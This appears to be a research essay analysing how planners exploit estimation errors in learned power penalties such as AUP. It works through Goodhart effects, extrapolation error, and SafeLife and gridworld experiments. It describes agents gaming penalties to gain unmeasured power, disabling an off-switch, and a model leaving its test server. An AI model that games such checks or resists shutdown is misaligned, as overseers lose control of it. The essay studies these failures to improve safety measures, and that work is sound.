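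*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result in a gridworld with apples to collect and shields that protect the agent from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed almost all of the difference, because those agents encountered situations with no monsters left. In the storeroom example, designers could vary keys and access separately, giving some robots a key without access and others access without a key.

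Collecting more data is least reliable when the agent is adversarial, because the data only show what the agent does while designers are collecting them. If the agent never uses a key during training, no number of training runs will show how much power a key gives it.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse, in which selection favours plans whose value is overestimated, and Goodhart's law, under which a proxy may stop tracking the goal once someone optimizes it. Arbital concludes that an AI optimizing a proxy will tend to find places where the proxy overstates the true value, and that a more powerful AI will find smaller flaws and magnify them.

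Arbital also distinguishes between the AI's current estimate, the formal target it is learning, and what people actually value. Learning should bring the estimate closer to the target, but it does not correct errors in the target. In AUP, the exact penalty is the target, and one of its errors is that it does not register the key hanging on a hook.

Critics object that the optimizer's curse predicts only that the chosen plan will fall short of its estimate, not that optimizing will make the outcome worse. A planner that only ranked plans, without predicting a penalty, could make the same choices and have no estimate to fall short of. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law, since the proxy remains as good a measure as it was before. Arbital admits that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse.

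The objection is largely right when errors are independent of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical post that takes up Arbital's unanswered question, shows that optimizing is then never worse on average than choosing at random. If errors are normally distributed or bounded, stronger selection keeps improving the result. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, very strong selection mostly picks options with extreme errors, and the chosen option is no better on average than a random one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. It calls Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimization is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* measured errors in learned reward models and found them consistent with the milder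 case, in which extreme errors are rare.

The AUP penalty can't fall below zero, so errors in the planner's favour can't be unlimited. But the floor also means that errors can't be fully independent of power, because the more power a plan gains, the further its penalty can be underestimated.

This is enough to make optimization harmful. Suppose nine out of ten plans have a task reward of 1 and no penalty, and the rest are powerful plans with a task reward of 2 and an exact penalty of 10. The estimated penalty for a powerful plan is 0 one time in ten and about 11.1 otherwise, so it is correct on average. With λ = 1, choosing a plan at random gives an average exact score of 0.1. Choosing the plan with the higher estimated score from two raises this average to 0.75. With ten plans to choose from, it falls to 0.14, and with a hundred it falls to −4.7, because the planner has probably found a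 powerful plan with an estimated penalty of 0.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with learned reward models, though they didn't study power penalties. As they optimized harder against a small reward model, the score from a large one rose and then fell. They show that if true values are normally distributed, independent noise that is normal or tightly bounded can't explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to extremal effects, such as a reward model that learned to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. They didn't expect adversarial effects from the models they used in 2022, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. The fall supports Yudkowsky's prediction that optimizing a proxy can do harm, but the optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain it.

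## Errors in states that only the penalized policy reaches

Extremal errors, which Gao and colleagues blamed for most of the fall in their experiment, appear when a planner leaves the range of the training data. A power penalty makes this more likely because the agent that gathers experience for the auxiliary Q-functions pursues different rewards from the agent that later acts under the penalty, so the two tend to visit different states. A Q-function is also trained partly on its own predictions, so missing data for some states distorts its values for others.

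Nearly all experiments on such errors concern Q-functions for task rewards. The 2020 SafeLife experiments used AUP but didn't measure the error in its penalty.

### Learning from later predictions

If the storeroom is ten steps away, a robot could learn the value of setting off by making the trip many times and averaging the discounted rewards. Q-learning instead updates after each step, using its learned value for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. This lets an agent learn from fragments of experience, including experience gathered by another policy, but the target it learns from is partly an estimate.

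*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) describes how the errors build up. Each update carries over the discounted error in the next state's value and adds any new error from fitting the target. The new errors are likely to be large for states and actions missing from the data, because training never directly reduces them there.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the error in a learned value in a simple case, where the path is deterministic, rewards are undiscounted and the value at the end is known. The error at any point on the path is the sum of the residuals from there to the end, where a residual is the gap between a learned value and the target built from the next step.

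Training only makes the individual residuals small, so the loss can be low while values at the start of a long path are badly wrong. If a typical residual is 0.1 and residuals are independent, 400 steps produce a typical error of 2 at the start. If the residuals all have the same sign, the error is 40. Discounting limits this build-up. At γ = 0.97, the setting Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, these errors would be about 0.4 and 3.3.

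More data doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks, after checking that the recordings covered the necessary behaviour. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and making the networks up to 35 times larger didn't help enough. They also built a puzzle in which the agent must learn one correct action for each of hundreds or thousands of states. As the puzzle grew, ordinary one-step bootstrapping got worse faster than a version that added up 64 actual rewards before relying on a prediction.

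Errors in the power estimate affect a penalty less when an action and the no-op lead to the same state a few steps later, because any error beyond that point cancels. The errors don't cancel when the action leads to a state that the no-op doesn't reach, and agents often gain power by reaching such states.

### Extrapolation error

The problem of missing data is usually called extrapolation error, a term from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018). It occurs when a Q-function assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs absent from its training data. The data may contain nothing similar, or too few examples to show how often each random outcome occurs. Even with enough examples, training gives every recorded step equal weight, so the network may be accurate in common situations but inaccurate in the ones that matter for a new policy.

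Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent trained as usual, choosing its own actions, while a second learned from the same recorded steps without choosing any. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. Its network overestimated the value of actions the expert never took, so the agent soon began to prefer them and failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports related failures in Atari games, where an agent has only a few actions to choose from.

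When the Q-function of the first Hopper agent overrated an action, the agent tried the action, got less reward than predicted and corrected the value. The second agent had no way to detect such errors in its own Q-function.

If designers train an auxiliary Q-function first and then freeze it, it is in the same position as the second agent. Continuing to train it would help only partly, because retraining on the states the policy visits has its own problems.

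### A shortcut with two untried doors

Suppose the cleaning robot has to end its shift in some room, and four auxiliary reward functions each give a reward of 1 for ending it in one particular room, with no discounting. If the robot does nothing or takes the plain route to its next job, it can end up in the kitchen or the lounge. If it takes a shortcut through a service corridor, it can also end up in the archive or the server room.

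The auxiliary values for the kitchen and lounge are 1 for every option. Those for the archive and server room are 1 after the shortcut and 0 after doing nothing, so the exact penalty for the shortcut is 2. In training, the robot used the corridor but never tried the doors to the archive and server room. Its learned values for those two rooms are 0 everywhere, and the estimated penalty is 0. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

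| Option | Task reward | Exact penalty | Exact score | Estimated penalty | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exact penalty favours the plain route, and the estimate favours the shortcut.

The zeros follow from storing the Q-values in a table. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed set of data settles on values in which every untried action keeps its initial value, which here was 0. A neural network instead extrapolates from whatever states look similar, so its estimates for untried actions could be almost anything.

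The training loss would not reveal the mistake. Even if the robot has crossed the hallway a million times, its learned archive value of 0 there matches the learned value of 0 in the corridor, so the residuals in Xu and colleagues' formula are zero at both places. The whole error of −1 comes from the residual at the untried door, and no training example includes that door.

A little experience of the shortcut can make the penalty less accurate than no experience. If the robot had never taken the shortcut, its learned values after it would be 0 for all four rooms. The penalty would then be 2, which is correct, but it would count an imaginary loss of the kitchen and the lounge instead of the real gain. This penalty would keep the robot out of the corridor. Once the robot has learned that the corridor leads to the two familiar rooms, the imaginary loss disappears, but the real gain is still missing.

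Starting every value at 1 instead of 0 would give the correct penalty of 2, because the untried doors would seem to lead everywhere. But this works only if the robot has no untried doors within reach after doing nothing. If it had one, all four rooms would also seem reachable after doing nothing, and the estimated penalty would drop back to 0.

### Policies that over-exploit a critic

The robot in the table always takes the option with the highest estimated score. A policy that only makes high-scoring options more likely would exploit the same error less. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) analyses policies that start from a base behaviour and multiply the probability of each action by exp(β × value), where a learned Q-function, or critic, supplies the value. If the critic's error never exceeds ε, the paper's bound on the distance between this policy and the one a perfect critic would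 produce grows exponentially with βε.

Suppose the robot starts out equally likely to take the shortcut or the plain route, and always takes one of them. With β = 1, it would take the shortcut 38% of the time under the exact scores and 62% under the estimated ones. With β = 5, the figures are 8% and 92%. The estimates are the same in both cases, but the policy depends on them more when β = 5.

Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) saw critics fail under this kind of pressure in their work on OGPO, a method for improving robot policies already trained on demonstrations. The policies are generative models that can produce widely varied actions, and training pushes them towards actions that the critic rates highly.

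Patil and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from an insertion task in which they varied whether the policy and the critic each received camera images or the exact state of the simulation. The policy learned well whenever the critic had the exact state, even if the policy itself had only images, but it failed whenever the critic had only images. They suggest that critics learn less accurately from images and are therefore easier to exploit. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, but it does show that the problem lies in the critic, since the policy could learn well from images.

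They also report that policies finished tasks faster and faster while success rates stalled or fluctuated. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the robot lost 1 point for every step until it finished, so the reward itself favored speed.

Patil and colleagues compared the critics' values with the returns from 32 actual runs at several points in training and found that the values swung between too high and too low. One remedy, having the policy also imitate its own successful runs, helped when the critic had the exact state but wasn't enough with images. A second remedy, which stabilized training with images too, was to use several critics and change the policy only when they all agreed that an action was better than average or all agreed that it was worse.

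A designer could apply the same rule to a power penalty, ignoring any apparent drop in power unless it appears in the estimates from several sets of auxiliary Q-functions. That should filter out errors that differ between the sets. It would not help with the shortcut, because every set trained on the same data would show the archive as out of reach.

### When caution about reward hides power

A critic's estimates can be too high or too low, but the optimizer's curse biases Q-learning towards overestimates. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed that this bias also appears when a separate policy network chooses the actions. On two simulated robots, they compared a popular algorithm's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were clearly too high.

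To reduce overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues train two critics and build every target from the lower of the two values. This can make values too low, but they call that far preferable to overestimation, because a policy avoids actions with low values and the error doesn't spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same advice. Underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the policy towards actions whose estimated values are falsely high.

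This reasoning holds for a reward the agent is trying to earn. In a power penalty, however, an auxiliary value that is too low can make an action's gain in power look small, so the agent favors that action instead of avoiding it.

The lower of two independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low, so taking the lower estimate reduces uncertain values most. This helps with a task reward because it steers the policy towards familiar states, but it causes errors in a penalty that compares an action with the no-op. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 after an unfamiliar action and 0.2 after the no-op. Taking the lower estimate reduces the first value by about 1.1 and the second by about 0.1, so the action's effect on power looks lower by 1 than it is. Considering only these average shifts, AUP gives no penalty to an action that adds 1 to attainable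 utility, and it penalizes an action that adds nothing because that action appears to lose 1.

Value estimates that are too low can also persist. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step forever, which is worth 110, or move to the second state and earn 1 per step, which is worth 100. Each update includes a random error of at most 1, and a second estimator evaluates the action that the first one prefers. The estimated value of the first state can then settle at 110, but also at about 101.2 or 100.2. At the lowest estimate, the agent chooses to stay only 62% of the time. This estimate is nearly 10 too low, but further updates leave it unchanged on average.

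Ren and colleagues show that taking the lower of two critics' estimates can cause the same problem in a slightly different example. They compare the points where learning stalls to saddle points, which may delay learning without stopping it permanently. With a power penalty, a long delay could leave the errors in place if designers stop training the auxiliary Q-functions before it ends.

Low values also discourage exploration. An auxiliary agent that undervalues unfamiliar states will tend to avoid them, leaving its Q-function with even less data about them. In *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) varied how pessimistic the critic and the policy were and found that the best setting depended on the task.

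Using the higher of the two critics' estimates wouldn't reliably fix the penalty. It could hide the loss when an action destroys options, and if it inflated the no-op's value, it would again hide gains. A more cautious rule would compute the whole penalty separately from each critic and use the larger result. The agent would then become more timid in unfamiliar places, where the critics' estimates differ. But in the service corridor, the penalty computed from either critic would still be 0.

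### AUP in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that AUP needed further research before it could be applied to large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues worked on this the following year. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Its task reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the final pattern of green cells differs from the one that would have developed without the agent.

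A random reward over billions of states would be nearly impossible to learn, so Turner and colleagues gave the agent a simpler auxiliary reward. Training had three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, then learned to reduce each observed screen to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
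2. For the next million steps, an agent pursued the auxiliary reward, and a Q-network learned from its experience.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The Q-network stayed frozen throughout.

Extrapolation error could plausibly arise in the third stage. The Q-network had learned from an agent trying to maximize the autoencoder's output, but the penalty depended on the network's values in states that a different agent reached while learning the task. The network probably also underestimated optimal values, because Turner and colleagues adapted it from the value function of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Such a function normally estimates how well the current policy does, not how well the best possible policy would do.

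They compared AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone. The agent earned reward for keeping grey cells in marked areas in the three "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" task.

| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
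| append-spawn (yellow cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on any change from the starting screen led to fewer side effects than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still, but also to less reward. In append-spawn, where the screen changes by itself, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues also tried replacing the autoencoder with a random function of the screen, which cut side effects by 48% in append-spawn but had little effect in the other tasks.

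A frozen Q-network trained on a different agent's behaviour still gave useful guidance for 3.9 million steps, which is evidence against any claim that a policy will quickly find ways around a learned penalty. However, the tests used the training levels, usually eight at a time, and the results varied with which levels the agents happened to get.

In append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues also let the autoencoder reduce the screen to 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and used random weighted sums of these as auxiliary rewards. In most settings, more numbers meant more side effects. The auxiliary agents also made less progress on these rewards, which presumably made the penalty's Q-function worse. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also worsened results, which surprised them because extra rewards had helped in their gridworlds. Even so, the worst version of AUP had fewer side effects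 than PPO for each number of training levels.

The experiments didn't measure whether the policy exploited errors in the estimate. Nobody compared the learned auxiliary values with the true ones in the states the policy visited, and in SafeLife nobody could calculate the true ones (exact comparison requires much smaller environments). A poor Q-function can also increase side effects without any exploitation, by making the penalty less informative about which actions to avoid. If the policy were exploiting errors, the penalty should be underestimated more in the states it chose than in similar states it passed over, and the difference should tend to grow during the 3.9 million steps.

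Turner and colleagues suggest other explanations for parts of the pattern. With a single number, task reward fell as they added training levels, perhaps because one number can't represent many different levels. AUP also learned some tasks faster than PPO once the penalty began, so the penalty may have acted partly as a shaping reward (an extra reward that guides learning). If so, some auxiliary rewards might work better because they guide the agent well, whether or not their Q-functions are accurate. The size of the auxiliary reward could also matter, because this version of AUP has no scale term. If a weighted sum of 64 numbers varies more than a single number, the same λ produces a heavier penalty.

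## When the most rewarding plans lie where power estimates are weakest

The frozen Q-network in SafeLife may have stayed useful partly because the penalized agent earned its reward by ordinary means, much like those of the agent whose experience trained the network. The case against learned penalties is stronger for tasks whose best plans look unlike the training data, and it rests on four premises:

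1. High task reward often requires unusual means.
2. Unusual means lead to states that the estimator has rarely seen.
3. Power estimates are worst in those states.
4. Unusual means often bring power.

If all four premises hold, the search for reward leads the planner to plans where the penalty is least accurate and matters most. Each premise has clear exceptions, but the argument doesn't need them to hold for most plans. The planner chooses only one plan, so a single plan that combines high reward with power the estimate misses can be enough to make the penalty fail.

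### Does high reward need unusual means?

Routine tasks are an exception. A robot that has mopped the same hallway a thousand times has probably already tried something close to the best way to mop it.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares these trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. Training made correct answers more frequent, but the base models could already produce the same lines of reasoning. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training went on. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports similar gains without further training. Its sampling method, which favours text to which the base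 model already assigns high probability, matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on three sets of problems.

In these cases, high reward came from selecting among behaviours the base model could already produce. If an estimator had been trained on a large sample of its outputs, that sample would have included many of these behaviours. A small sample might not have, because a base model may produce a given line of reasoning only once in hundreds of attempts.

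Harder problems can require reasoning that a base model almost never produces. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers found the problems at the edge of a base model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from three families. The gain at 256 attempts suggests that the models had learned new reasoning of this kind.

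None of this work measured power, and solving a mathematics problem gives a system little power. Still, the results suggest that optimizing for reward moves a planner away from familiar behaviour mainly when that behaviour can't solve the task.

### When unusual plans reach unfamiliar states

An unusual plan can still lead to a familiar state. If a robot takes a strange route to the kitchen, its Q-values in the kitchen are still based on plenty of experience. In a small enough environment, random exploration also reaches almost every state. Turner and colleagues had their gridworld agents explore at random for 4,000 episodes, then take random actions a fifth of the time for another 2,000.

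Learned values are unreliable where data are missing, but they aren't necessarily too low. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives one reason to expect underestimates for powerful plans. A network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data, and this constant tends to be close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a Q-network trained to minimize squared error, that guess would be the average of its training targets.

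Suppose the average storeroom value in training was 4, doing nothing is also worth 4, and a strange plan would raise the value to 9. If the network's estimate for the strange plan reverts to 4, the estimated penalty is 0 instead of 5. The same tendency to revert to the average would make the network overestimate the value of an unfamiliar dead end. But estimates don't always revert to the average. When Q-functions are trained on their own predictions, their estimates can drift upwards, as they did in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments with the one-legged robot. So it seems plausible, but not certain, that the network would underestimate unfamiliar power.

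### Does high reward bring power?

Song and colleagues modified an administration task in WebArena, a suite of simulated websites, so that the agent first had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. Logging in earns no reward, but the agent can't do the task without it. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones.

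The estimator detected this gain in power, which counts against the claim that estimates fail on such steps, but its training data included the successful logins. Neither GPT-4o without memory nor the smaller GPT-4o-mini ever logged in, so an estimator trained only on their runs would have had no example of what a valid password makes possible.

In the same work, the link between reward and estimated empowerment varied by task. Across four models, estimated empowerment rose with reward in three WebArena domains, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. In the shopping domain the relationship was flat, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. In a customer-service test the relationship reversed, because smaller models invented invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages, and the estimator wrongly counted this variety as influence. These comparisons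 are between models rather than between one planner's options, so they are only a rough guide to what a planner would face.

Another case from Song and colleagues shows that an estimate can be a poor measure of ability but still useful as a safety penalty. On Reddit tasks, one model left the test server for the real internet in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the empowerment estimate, since the model failed its tasks. In a power penalty, however, a high estimate would be useful for those runs, because a designer would want to discourage the model from leaving the test server.

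Sometimes the most rewarding action even reduces the agent's power. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earned the whole task reward and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn no auxiliary reward.

### When selection raises power

How strongly reward and power must go together before a penalized planner gains power has an exact answer if all the quantities are jointly normal. Treat the exact penalty P as the amount of power a plan gains. The planner ranks plans by R − λP − λe, and choosing a high score raises the average of P exactly when P and the score have a positive covariance. Multiplying that covariance by λ and rearranging gives

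Cov(R, λP) > Var(λP) + Cov(λP, λe)

The left side measures how far reward rises with weighted power. The variance on the right is the deterrent that an exact penalty provides. If the estimator understates power more for plans that gain more of it, the last term is negative, which weakens the deterrent.

Independent noise has zero covariance with power, so it weakens the effect of a penalty that lowers power but cannot reverse it.

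Now suppose the estimator understates power by a fixed fraction *f*, and let *b* be the average task reward that comes with each extra unit of power, or Cov(R, P) / Var(P). The condition becomes

b > λ(1 − f)

which is the condition for an exact penalty with its weight reduced by the fraction *f*. A network that shrinks its estimates of power towards a constant has the same effect, since adding a constant doesn't change a covariance.

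For example, let *b* = 0.5 and λ = 1, give power a variance of 1, and add an independent part of task reward that also has a variance of 1. A planner that compares 1,000 plans then chooses plans with the following average power:

| Penalty | Power of the chosen plan, relative to an average plan |
|---|---|
| None | +1.45 |
| Exact | −1.45 |
| Exact plus independent noise of variance 1 | −1.08 |
| Understates power by 50% | 0 |
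| Understates power by 80% | +0.93 |

When the estimator misses 80% of each plan's power, the penalty still helps, but harder selection now increases power. A designer who knew this fraction could restore the exact penalty by multiplying λ by five. That wouldn't work if the estimator were accurate for familiar plans and understated power only for unfamiliar ones, because no single weight would suit both.

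### A faulty penalty can be worse than none

In the table, even a bad penalty leaves the planner with less power than no penalty would, but uneven errors can reverse this. Suppose λ = 1 and the planner has two plans. The estimator measures plan A's power correctly but misses all of plan B's.

| Plan | Task reward | Power gained | Estimated penalty | Score with exact penalty | Score with estimated penalty |
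|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9.9 | 50 | 0 | −40.1 | 9.9 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks A because its reward is slightly higher. It also picks A with the exact penalty. With the estimated penalty, it picks B, which brings ten times as much power as A and slightly less reward.

The accurate penalty on A makes the planner switch to B. The underestimate for B isn't enough to explain the harm, since B's power also goes unpenalized when λ is zero. Penalizing the power that the estimator detects makes the power it misses relatively more attractive. Raising λ makes this worse, and the planner chooses B at any λ above 0.02.

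How often this happens depends on how close the plans are in reward. The estimated penalty does extra harm only when B's reward is between 5 and 10. Above 10, the planner would pick B even without a penalty, and below 5 it would pick A with or without one. But a planner with many options probably has several that earn nearly the same reward, so it seems unwise to assume that an imperfect penalty does no harm. Tests confined to familiar plans would not reveal the problem, because the penalty is accurate for those plans.

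### Using the task reward as the auxiliary reward

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP in which the agent's own task reward serves as the auxiliary reward. Turner's worry was that an agent could become much better at its own task without becoming measurably better at a separate auxiliary goal. It might, for instance, build a machine that holds it back whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal. If both goals are the same, this trick would also hold the agent back from its task. Leaving out a scale term, the reward in Turner's later formulation is

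R(s, a) − λ × max(V(s′) − V(s″), 0)

where V is the attainable utility of the task reward, s′ is the state after the action and s″ the state after the no-op. The penalty covers only gains, and it ignores reward that the agent collects immediately.

This version may also change which estimation errors a planner exploits. Suppose a planner looks one step ahead and relies on a learned V for everything after that. An action leads to a state worth 9, doing nothing leads to a state worth 2, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. With correct values and no immediate reward, the action scores 0.9 × 9 − 0.5 × 7 = 4.6. If the learned value after the action is 5 instead of 9, the weighted penalty falls by 2 but the expected task return falls by 3.6, so the score drops to 3.0. If the penalty used a separate auxiliary reward, the same underestimate would lower only the penalty, and the score would rise to 6.6.

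An error in V(s′) changes the score by γ − λ times the error, as long as the action still appears to be a gain. When λ is below γ, the planner therefore favours plans whose future value is overestimated. The penalty for those plans is too high, which is the safer direction for the error. But γ − λ also multiplies the true value, so the cancellation doesn't make the score more accurate. At λ = γ, the error disappears along with any incentive to reach a better state. The errors cancel only if the planner and the penalty use the same learned values, so they would not cancel for a planner that simulates its task returns.

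Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that such a penalty doesn't measure power. Suppose the world is deterministic, doing nothing leaves it unchanged, and the agent never makes its own position worse. The penalty at each step is then λ times the increase in V. With discounting, these penalties add up to a constant plus kV(s) for every later state s the agent visits, where k = λ(1 − γ)/γ. The penalty for reaching a state is therefore proportional to how good that state is for the agent's task.

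A robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the kitchen would incur a penalty of 0.9λ for moving from two steps away to one step away. This move only brings it closer to its goal and gives it no new key or resources.

Turner's scale term divides the penalty by how much worse doing nothing is than acting optimally. Shah showed algebraically that every optimal step that beats doing nothing then receives a penalty of λ/γ, regardless of the size of the gain. Shah thought this was closer to asking an agent to settle for a good-enough result than to limiting its power, and preferred separate auxiliary rewards as a proxy.

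Turner replied that the idea was sound even if the equations were wrong. In Turner's example, a factory manager asks an employee to make as many paperclips as possible this month without increasing production capacity. Turner argued that making ten paperclips a day is clearly different from making ten a day after taking over a conglomerate that could make millions. Shah answered that the instruction works only because people already have some grasp of "production capacity", and that even then it is unclear whether repairing a machine or making people work longer hours would count as increasing it.

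Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the penalty would miss disasters that don't help the agent. If an AI system earned its reward by designing viruses, the penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from letting a virus escape. She also criticized the lack of testing. Turner had tried the method only in a gridworld with an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas with the original version it did so when λ was 1 or lower.

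Turner later accepted much of this criticism, agreeing that the equation penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective and that penalizing average gains across many goals gives more sensible incentives. Turner still thought there might be a good way to penalize an agent for becoming better able to pursue its own goal.

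## Comparing learned penalties with exact ones in small environments

The arguments so far show how a planner could exploit errors in a learned penalty. Researchers can measure how much it does so in an environment small enough to list every state, where they can compute the exact penalty and compare the learned one with it.

### Computing the exact penalty

The usual method is dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. One version, value iteration, starts every state's value at zero. It then goes through all the states repeatedly, replacing each value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the next state's value.

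Suppose the robot is one step from the kitchen, γ = 0.9, and each step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1. After one sweep, the kitchen has a value of 1 and the robot's current state has a value of 0. These values rise to 1.9 and 0.9 after two sweeps and to 2.71 and 1.71 after three. With more sweeps, they approach the correct values of 10 and 9.

Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the values always converge, though slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.996, reducing an error of 250 to 0.01 can take about 2,500 sweeps. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that value iteration often finds the best policy long before the values settle. But an AUP penalty depends on the values themselves, so computing it accurately requires continuing until they settle.

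Researchers would repeat this for each auxiliary reward and then look one step ahead from each state to get the Q-values. With 1,000 states, five actions and 30 auxiliary rewards, there would be 150,000 Q-values, which any laptop can store. The method also needs a model of what every action does in every state.

### Measuring the exploitation gap

With both penalties available, the measurement has four steps:

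1. Train the auxiliary Q-functions and record the state-action pairs they learned from.
2. Compute the exact penalty by dynamic programming.
3. Run the same planner against each penalty, keeping the task reward and λ the same.
4. Take the policy chosen under the learned penalty, and average the penalty error over the training pairs, over all pairs in the environment, and over the pairs that this policy visits.

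The exploitation gap is the average error on the training pairs minus the average error on the policy's pairs. It is positive if the learned penalty is lower, relative to the exact penalty, on the policy's pairs than on the training pairs. The errors must keep their signs because the planner cannot exploit an overestimate.

In the service-corridor example, the learned penalty was too low by 2 for the shortcut and correct for the plain route and for doing nothing. Suppose the shortcut made up 1% of the training data. The average error is then −0.02 on the training data and −0.67 across the three options, but the error for the shortcut, which the planner chose, is −2. The gap between the training average and the error for the chosen option is 1.98. Testing the penalty only on data like the training data would have made it look nearly perfect.

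A gap can also appear without selection for errors if the task takes every good policy to unfamiliar states. Distinguishing the two causes requires also running the planner against the exact penalty. If the learned penalty is just as wrong in the states that the resulting policy visits, the gap probably comes from unfamiliarity alone. In the corridor example, the planner with the exact penalty takes the plain route, where the error is 0, so the whole gap comes from selection.

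The comparison should also include the two policies' exact scores, since an exploited error may lower the exact score only slightly. Here the shortcut has an exact score of 0 and the plain route 0.5. Researchers should repeat all of this with newly trained Q-functions, as one bad set could be due to luck.

### The AUP gridworlds

The first AUP experiments had most of the pieces needed for this measurement. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds with episodes of at most 20 steps, and each gridworld tested for a different mistake:

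- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back to reduce the penalty.
- **Interference:** blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a reward between 0 and 1. An agent called Model-free AUP learned the auxiliary Q-functions over 6,000 episodes while learning its own policy by Q-learning. The default penalty weight was 0.67.

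Turner and colleagues also tested planners that had a perfect model of the gridworld and searched for the best plan over nine steps. The AUP planners took their auxiliary Q-values from the model-free agent, so their penalties were still learned estimates.

The planner with the full AUP design got the best possible outcome in all five gridworlds. Model-free AUP did so in every gridworld except Correction. A Q-learning agent with no penalty failed in Options, Damage and Correction.

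Better planning against a learned penalty did no visible harm here, and in Correction it helped. This is limited evidence against the idea that any capable planner will defeat a learned penalty, because random exploration covers a small gridworld well and leaves few large errors to find. The results also show only whether an agent made the mistake. No planner in the experiment used exact Q-values, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the errors mattered.

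The failure in Correction is the off-switch problem again and is unrelated to estimation. The penalty compares disabling the switch with waiting for a single step. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, even the exact penalty is only about 0.003 after scaling and weighting, while reaching the goal earns 1.

The planner passed the test with the same learned Q-values because it compared the two choices after several further steps of inaction.

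Estimation did seem to matter in Options, where performance was best at γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ moved closer to 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the drop to the auxiliary Q-functions needing more experience as γ approaches 1.

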